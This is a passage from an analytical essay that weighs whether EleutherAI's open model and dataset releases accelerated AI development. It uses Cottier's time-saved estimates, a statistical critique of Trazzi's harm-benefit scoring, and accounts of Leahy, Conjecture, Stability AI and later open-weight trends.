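| No open code for training GPT-3 | EleutherAI (GPT-NeoX-20B) | 2 months later | 1 to 6 months |
| No open code for training GPT-3 | Meta (OPT-175B) | 2 weeks later | 1 to 6 weeks |
| No ready-made dataset or code to prepare one | EleutherAI (GPT-NeoX-20B) | 4 weeks later | 1 to 10 weeks |

The six-month figure matters most, because it measures the damage that EleutherAI said had already happened. Cottier began by asking when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. Extending the average trend in training computation gave a date 25 months after the real one. Allowing for the fact that the biggest models run well ahead of the average gave 2 months. One researcher at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30%, 50%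 and 20%:

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Cottier then made a judgement call to cut this to six months. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had said that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising, and interest in language models had been growing since 2018. But Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to work that his colleagues had already begun. The interval is so wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about either company's plans before GPT-3.

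According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and lacked only the insight that scaling up language models was so useful. This supports EleutherAI's view that the important insight was already public, but not the figure of 99%. If GPT-3 sped up the leading labs by six months and later code releases sped them up by at most one, the releases had at most a sixth of GPT-3's effect. The true fraction could be far lower, but the study doesn't show that it was as low as 1%.

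The ceiling also applies only to code. Cottier argued that the top developers had private software that did the same job, but allowed for an exception if someone published a big efficiency gain that was new even to them. Google's use of GPT-J-6B's parallel layers in PaLM comes closest to this exception. It saved about two weeks per 100 days of training, which is less than a month, though Google would save time again on every later model that used the design.

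Among followers, Meta saved perhaps a week by Cottier's estimate, about a tenth of the roughly 78 days that the OPT project took. Cottier was unsure of even that saving, because borrowed data can create more work than it saves, and Meta's complaints about duplicates in the Pile suggest that it did create some. EleutherAI's own delays may be a better guide to how much time its releases saved small groups. If the lack of a codebase and dataset delayed EleutherAI by about three months, a similar group starting in 2022 might have saved up to that much time by using EleutherAI's. The group would still have needed the hardware. Cottier estimated the computing cost of OPT-175B at $6 million, including trial runs, with a 90% interval of $4 million to $10 million.

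This cost probably explains why the many new competitors that people feared had not appeared by 2022. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from a company with more than $10 million that worked on machine learning, or from a partnership with one. No university, volunteer group or very small company had built one alone. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the biggest help to developers, followed by donated computing and then open-source training tools, mainly NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

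Despite these findings, Rethink Priorities recommended that developers stop publishing large new datasets and consider letting people train models on the data without receiving a copy. The reason was what the study calls a "diffusion cascade", in which tools, datasets, smaller models and published details each fill a gap until a developer can build a model that its original maker kept secret. Cottier gives the Pile as one example. A release that saves each follower only a week or two can still matter if there are many followers and many such releases.

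These estimates are Cottier's judgement, and the six-month estimate rests on comments from three of the roughly 30 people who contributed. Cottier gives two different figures, one month and two weeks, for the time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's published training settings. Cottier also warned that many of the estimates span a factor of ten and that the conclusions come from a handful of cases in one field. The evidence stops in 2022, before Meta released LLaMA, so it can't show whether EleutherAI's data and methods mattered more once large companies began releasing strong models. I have more confidence in the ordering, in which leaders gained little and smaller developers gained more, than in any single figure.

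### Trazzi's scoring

Trazzi defended EleutherAI's record in the 2022 LessWrong thread where Ofer objected to the project's momentum. Trazzi's estimate covers benefits as well as harms. A score of −1 means as much harm as publishing the GPT-3 paper caused, and +1 means enough good to cancel that harm. Each range is an 80% interval, so Trazzi saw a 10% chance that the true value lay below it and a 10% chance that it lay above.

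| Effect of EleutherAI | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Future open models built with its existing infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J-6B | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
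| Making alignment researchers more interested in existing AI methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two groups could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Trazzi's total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi added up the low ends and the high ends and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good", but admitted that probability doesn't work this way. The total reaches −1 only if all eight lines come out near their low ends. If the lines are independent, a bad result on one will usually come with a better result on another, and the chance that all eight fall below their low ends is one in a hundred million. On that assumption, Trazzi's range is closer to a 99.9% interval than an 80% one.

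For independent quantities that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the midpoints add up and so do the squares of the half-widths. The midpoints sum to 1.14. The half-width of the total is

$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.0375^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.375^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.225^2} \approx 0.84$$

The 80% interval is then about 0.3 to 2.0. This correction seems to make EleutherAI look better, but it assumes that the lines are independent, which is doubtful. All four benefits depend on whether alignment work with language models turns out to be useful, and the harms similarly depend on how dangerous it is to spread the means of building such models. Some lines also overlap, since giving machine-learning researchers a place to learn about alignment is one way to make them more interested in it.

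The answer changes a good deal with the assumption:

| Assumption | 80% interval | Chance of net harm |
|---|---|---|
| All eight lines are independent | 0.3 to 2.0 | 4% |
| The first four move together, as do the last four, but the two groups are independent | −0.4 to 2.7 | 17% |
| All eight move together | −1 to 3.275 | 25% |

Trazzi's simple addition is correct in the last case. The middle case seems the most reasonable, though a larger community would probably have increased both the harms and the benefits, which would narrow the range somewhat. If one accepts Trazzi's eight guesses, EleutherAI is more likely to have been good than bad under any of these assumptions.

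### What the positive total depends on

The first four lines, which cover the releases and the interest in scaling, add up to between −1.9 and −0.025 by Trazzi's method, with a midpoint of −0.96. At that midpoint, one of EleutherAI's defenders scored this part of its work as nearly as harmful as the GPT-3 paper. That is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's claim that the paper had done over 99% of the damage. The estimate has no separate line for GPT-NeoX-20B, the group's biggest model.

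Trazzi may have overestimated the harm. More than half of the −0.96 comes from future models, and EleutherAI soon stopped trying to build bigger ones. Cottier's estimates also suggest a smaller harm. If harm is proportional to the time gained by the leading laboratories, and the GPT-3 paper gained them six months, then −0.96 corresponds to nearly six more months. Cottier estimated that released code gained them at most one month, or about −0.17. This conversion is crude because it leaves out followers, hype and norms, but it suggests that the two estimates differ by a lot.

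Trazzi's positive total comes entirely from the other four lines, which have a midpoint of 2.1. They concern people's careers and interests, and none directly requires publishing a model. A critic could accept all of Trazzi's numbers and still say that EleutherAI should have kept the community and withheld the models.

It is hard to judge whether that was possible. Volunteers came to build an open GPT-3, and fewer would have given months of work to something they couldn't share. Their practical knowledge of large models, which Trazzi counted as part of the benefit, came from building them. The hardware was also partly tied to release. Leahy told Shevlane that EleutherAI tested equipment for CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied the processors, and in return could train its model and release it for free. But CoreWeave mainly wanted to learn what such training required, which it could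 have done without a public download. EleutherAI could also have given the weights only to vetted researchers. And some core members might have moved into alignment anyway, since Leahy was already discussing the risks before EleutherAI existed.

Whether the releases did more good than harm depends heavily on f, the share of the community's benefit that would have disappeared without them. Using Trazzi's midpoints, the net value of the releases was 2.1f − 0.96, which is positive if f is above about 46%. With Cottier's much lower figure for the harm, the threshold is 8%. Neither Trazzi nor Cottier estimated f.

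## Hype, new companies and the norm of open release

Cottier's estimates of time saved leave out most of the effects on hype and norms that critics raised. The evidence on those effects comes from statements by the people involved and companies' public actions. It shows who was connected to whom more clearly than it shows what would have happened without EleutherAI.

### Excitement about scaling

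Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis* that the GPT-3 paper met "remarkably little interest from researchers" in May 2020, and that OpenAI had not published a blog post to promote it. Cottier found that excitement surged later, once people with access to OpenAI's API started showing on Twitter what the model could do.

This order of events weakens EleutherAI's claim that the paper did nearly all the damage as soon as it came out. Many researchers evidently had to see the model work before they took it seriously, and a model that anyone can download also lets them do that. But the demonstrations that caused the surge used OpenAI's own model, which was almost nine times the size of EleutherAI's largest model, and they came months before GPT-Neo. EleutherAI began that July and was more a result of the excitement than a cause of it.

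Press coverage of EleutherAI came mostly from technology sites. VentureBeat profiled the volunteers and later reported, in a June 2021 headline, that EleutherAI claimed its new model approached GPT-3's performance. A month later InfoQ, a site for software developers, called GPT-J-6B a "GPT-3 clone", though it had 3.4% of GPT-3's parameters. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought that volunteers had nearly caught up with OpenAI, as critics feared. But most readers of these sites were probably following AI already, and such headlines seem unlikely to have changed anyone's plans at DeepMind.

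Leahy made a similar point in the 2022 interview with Trazzi. He saw "a lot of hindsight bias" in the complaint that EleutherAI had drawn attention to scaling. He said that everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already knew about it, and that only the alignment community had missed it. DeepMind finished training Gopher before EleutherAI had released anything, which supports his claim about the leading laboratories.

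His answer doesn't cover everyone else, and another part of the interview counts against it. Leahy said he knew several professors who had come to EleutherAI "through the scaling memes" and then decided that alignment might be important. He presented this as a benefit, and it may well be one. But scaling attracted them first, and his anecdote leaves out anyone who came for the same reason and never became interested in alignment.

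Nobody has measured how many such people there were. Cottier couldn't tell whether Google and DeepMind had reacted to inside information about GPT-3, to the paper or to the later excitement, and was very uncertain whether hype had changed their decisions much. Since the effect of GPT-3's own publicity is so hard to detect, EleutherAI's smaller share probably can't be isolated.

Attention to EleutherAI did lead to some funding. In late 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of GitHub, told the group he loved its work and donated to it. He also asked Leahy whether he had ever thought of starting a company, and later invested in the one Leahy started. But Friedman hardly needed persuading about language models, since GitHub had launched Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, that summer. EleutherAI probably influenced which AI projects he funded more than whether he funded AI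 at all.

### Stability AI and CoreWeave

The company was Conjecture, which Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour set up in London to do alignment research for profit. In June 2023 anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, part of which concerned EleutherAI. They accused Leahy of adding to "race dynamics", the competition that pushes AI developers to move faster. As evidence, they mainly cited Stability AI, which had raised $100 million and promoted an image generator called Stable Diffusion.

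The critics call EleutherAI "pivotal" in Stability's creation. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on the EleutherAI server and recruited much of his first team there. Stability later employed some of EleutherAI's key staff and supplied much of EleutherAI's computing. Mostaque said in February 2023 that "Eleuther basically split into two", with the capabilities people going to Stability and the alignment people to Conjecture. He had some reason to exaggerate the connection, but EleutherAI also lists Stable Diffusion among the projects its members helped start or contributed to.

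This is the best-documented case of EleutherAI helping to create a new competitor, but its importance for catastrophic risk is less clear. Stable Diffusion makes pictures, and its method came from academic researchers. The critics conceded that Stability hadn't, to their knowledge, made much algorithmic progress. They worried more about another well-funded developer that called itself an AGI laboratory, and about open models making a future moratorium harder to enforce. Stability never became a leading developer of language models, and Mostaque stepped down as chief executive in March 2024. The company did help make generative AI famous in the months before ChatGPT, which is stronger support for the concern about hype.

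CoreWeave, which donated the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B, also gained from the arrangement. It learned what such training required and used EleutherAI's models to sell a text-generation service called GooseAI. The anonymous critics guessed that EleutherAI had done less safety work because it wanted to please sponsors like CoreWeave, but they gave no direct evidence.

They gave less weight to what CoreWeave learned from EleutherAI, which may have mattered more. CoreWeave has since become a major supplier of computing to AI developers, including OpenAI. A company that rents out processors has a strong reason to learn how customers train large models, so it would have found another tester eventually. But EleutherAI was an early one, and an estimate of its influence based only on who copied its code would leave this out.

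### The warning and the "unforced error"

The critics also reported that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Leahy's own account suggests the warning was sound. He told Trazzi that some groups had split off from EleutherAI, or were "distant cousins" of it, and believed in open release by default. He strongly disagreed with them and thought what they were making was "not a good idea". Leahy could set conditions on what EleutherAI released, but he couldn't make people keep to them after they left. In a joke in EleutherAI's second-year history, the newest organisation to come out of its server is EleutherAI itself, which was by then turning into a non-profit institute.

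The critics found Leahy's arguments for the releases plausible and said it was contested whether releasing open models closer to the state of the art was beneficial. But they called it an "unforced error" that EleutherAI made no gesture towards cautious publication, such as giving vetted researchers early access.

That criticism seems fair. EleutherAI said it wanted to help safety researchers, and a few months of restricted access would have served most of them while showing other developers that even an open-source group could pause before publishing. It would have given the volunteers some administrative work and delayed other users. It also might not have worked, since Meta tried restricted access with LLaMA a year later and lost control of the weights within about a week.

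Conjecture's leadership called the assessment "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, so they did not address what it said about Stability AI. On acceleration, they replied that the critics were "pointing the finger in the wrong direction". They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market and investors demanded it, and that anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban.

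The critics partly agreed. They wrote that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic, and they considered OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world", but they didn't think this excused anyone else. The comparison puts the complaint about Conjecture in proportion, but it doesn't cover EleutherAI, which they judged more harshly. They thought EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety goals and had sped up capabilities through Stability.

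### What EleutherAI held back

Leahy's best evidence that EleutherAI took its own limits seriously is the research it withheld. He told Trazzi that the group had discovered at least two advances in capabilities "ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This often improves the answer, and the technique became one of the most important in the field. EleutherAI published the idea later, and Google researchers described it in a paper in January 2022.

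If Leahy is right, the group could keep a secret when it saw a reason to, which its critics rarely acknowledged. But his account also weakens the main argument for the releases, that EleutherAI was too far behind to affect the frontier. A group that finds two advances before anyone else has something to teach the leading laboratories, even if its models are small. Open weights also make such discoveries more likely, because they let many more people experiment with large models.

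EleutherAI's decision to stop at 20 billion parameters is weaker evidence of restraint, because the shortage of hardware and the arrival of other developers' models are enough to explain it.

EleutherAI also kept copying models that companies had withheld. In 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model for mathematics, but never gave mathematicians access to it. Biderman told the US Senate forum that EleutherAI had set out to reproduce it with several academics and had just released its first models for mathematics. She said a dozen academics had thanked her when she mentioned the project at a workshop. She thought the harm was the research lost by withholding the model, and she saw no comparable danger in a small mathematical model, though a critic would call the project capabilities research.

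### Leahy's changes of position

The anonymous critics cited Leahy's record on releases as a reason not to rely on his later caution. In July 2019 he published the code for his copy of GPT-2 along with some smaller models, and planned to release the full version. Others talked him out of it, and he waited until 13 November, a week after OpenAI released its own full version. He admitted that his copy was much weaker than he had first claimed. By 2021 he was arguing for the release of larger models at EleutherAI, and in July 2022 Conjecture announced a policy of keeping its research secret by default.

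Leahy denies that this was a reversal. After giving up control of EleutherAI, he wrote that it had never held that "everything should be released in all scenarios". He said it released particular models for particular reasons, and held back or delayed several findings because it thought they were dangerous. In the interview with Trazzi, he said that releasing GPT-J-6B "may have been a mistake", though he didn't think it was one, and he pointed to the interpretability research that used it.

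Most of Leahy's record fits a rule against pushing the frontier. Conjecture kept secret new findings that might advance it, and EleutherAI's models trailed GPT-3. That rule doesn't explain why his approach changed between 2019 and 2021. He withheld his GPT-2 copy to avoid setting a bad precedent, even though OpenAI already had a better model. The same objection applied to GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B, but by then he no longer found it persuasive. So he changed his mind about release norms, even if not about dangerous capabilities.

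He has since moved much further towards restriction. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a campaign group, as its US director. He believes superintelligence should be illegal everywhere, because any country that built it would be destroyed, as Ashby (2026) reported in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. EleutherAI's most prominent founder therefore now wants controls that openly available weights would make harder to enforce, though he could hold this position without regretting the release of a 6-billion-parameter model in 2021.

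### OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA

If EleutherAI made open release normal, other developers' later releases should show the effect. Three large releases followed GPT-NeoX-20B within about a year, on quite different terms.

| Model | Date | Who could get the weights | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | Anyone | Almost any, including commercial |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Non-commercial research |
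| BLOOM | July 2022 | Anyone | Commercial use allowed, with a list of forbidden uses |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Researchers whom Meta approved, until the leak | Non-commercial research |

All three developers gave reasons much like EleutherAI's. Meta's OPT team complained that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how large models work and from fixing problems such as bias and toxicity. BigScience said that academics, non-profits and smaller companies could hardly create or use such models, and that it was releasing BLOOM to change this. Meta's LLaMA team hoped to widen access with models small enough to run on modest hardware.

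Cottier described EleutherAI, OPT and BLOOM as parts of one reaction to the secrecy of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. That fits what the developers said, but it makes EleutherAI's influence hard to isolate, because groups that objected to the same closed models would give the same reasons even if they had never heard of each other. BLOOM has the clearest link, since several EleutherAI members worked on it, but its developers said they were responding to the companies that kept their models private, and French public agencies paid for the computing.

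Meta seems even less likely to have been imitating EleutherAI. It had already released its FairSeq models in 2021, and it released both OPT-175B and LLaMA on stricter terms than EleutherAI's. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people might qualify for access to OPT-175B, with a 90% interval of 200 to 3,000. Access to LLaMA was also restricted at first, but about a week after the announcement someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and after that anyone could get them. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 openly and allowed most companies to use it commercially. By then Meta was competing with ChatGPT, and the leak had shown how many people wanted to build on its models. Either is a more obvious explanation for the change than EleutherAI's example from the year before.

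The practice of open release was also older than EleutherAI. In October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, Google published the weights of T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-J-6B. Critics who hoped that OpenAI's caution would spread faced an established practice at one of the world's largest AI developers.

The companies that had begun to withhold their best models kept doing so, although critics had feared that EleutherAI would make withholding look pointless. Google didn't release LaMDA or PaLM, and Iulia Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason. Cottier expected the three leading developers to become more closed over time.

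EleutherAI published its training data and code as well as its weights, but the practice that spread was narrower. Biderman said that by 2023 even companies that still released their weights were disclosing less about how they trained their models, because openness brought legal risk and little reward. She also said that, of the five largest public language models at the time, only the smallest came from the United States. The others came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia. Governments and companies in those countries had their own reasons to build and share models, so it would be odd to credit EleutherAI with all of that work.

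### Open weights in 2025 and 2026

When asked about releasing the weights of OpenAI's models, which the company had kept private, Sam Altman said, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", but added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed (Willison, 2025). He was speaking less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, with open weights. OpenAI published open-weight models of its own in August 2025.

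Models larger than any that EleutherAI trained now run on personal computers. In November 2026 Willison posted about using a laptop to run Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Cottier predicted in 2022 that developers would keep responding to closed models by releasing open ones for at least five more years, and so far they have. Cottier also said they might eventually stop, either because the leading developers got too far ahead to copy or because the followers decided their own models had become too dangerous to release.

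If open models do become that dangerous, EleutherAI's original argument for releasing them no longer works. In 2021 EleutherAI judged models of GPT-3's size safe enough to release, so that researchers could study them before later models became dangerous. That reasoning depends on open models being weak in absolute terms, so it gives little support to releasing a much stronger model merely because it is weaker than the most advanced ones. EleutherAI acknowledged this when it tied its case to the circumstances of each release.

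EleutherAI still holds that a handful of companies shouldn't make all the decisions about AI, and it still publishes models and data, but much of its work now aims to make open weights safer. Its staff of about 15 develops safeguards meant to survive retraining or changes to a model's internals, and it runs an accelerator programme for this kind of work with FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. One such safeguard is the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which has to be done before training because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. EleutherAI can apply it only to its own models, so other developers of open models must decide whether to do the same.
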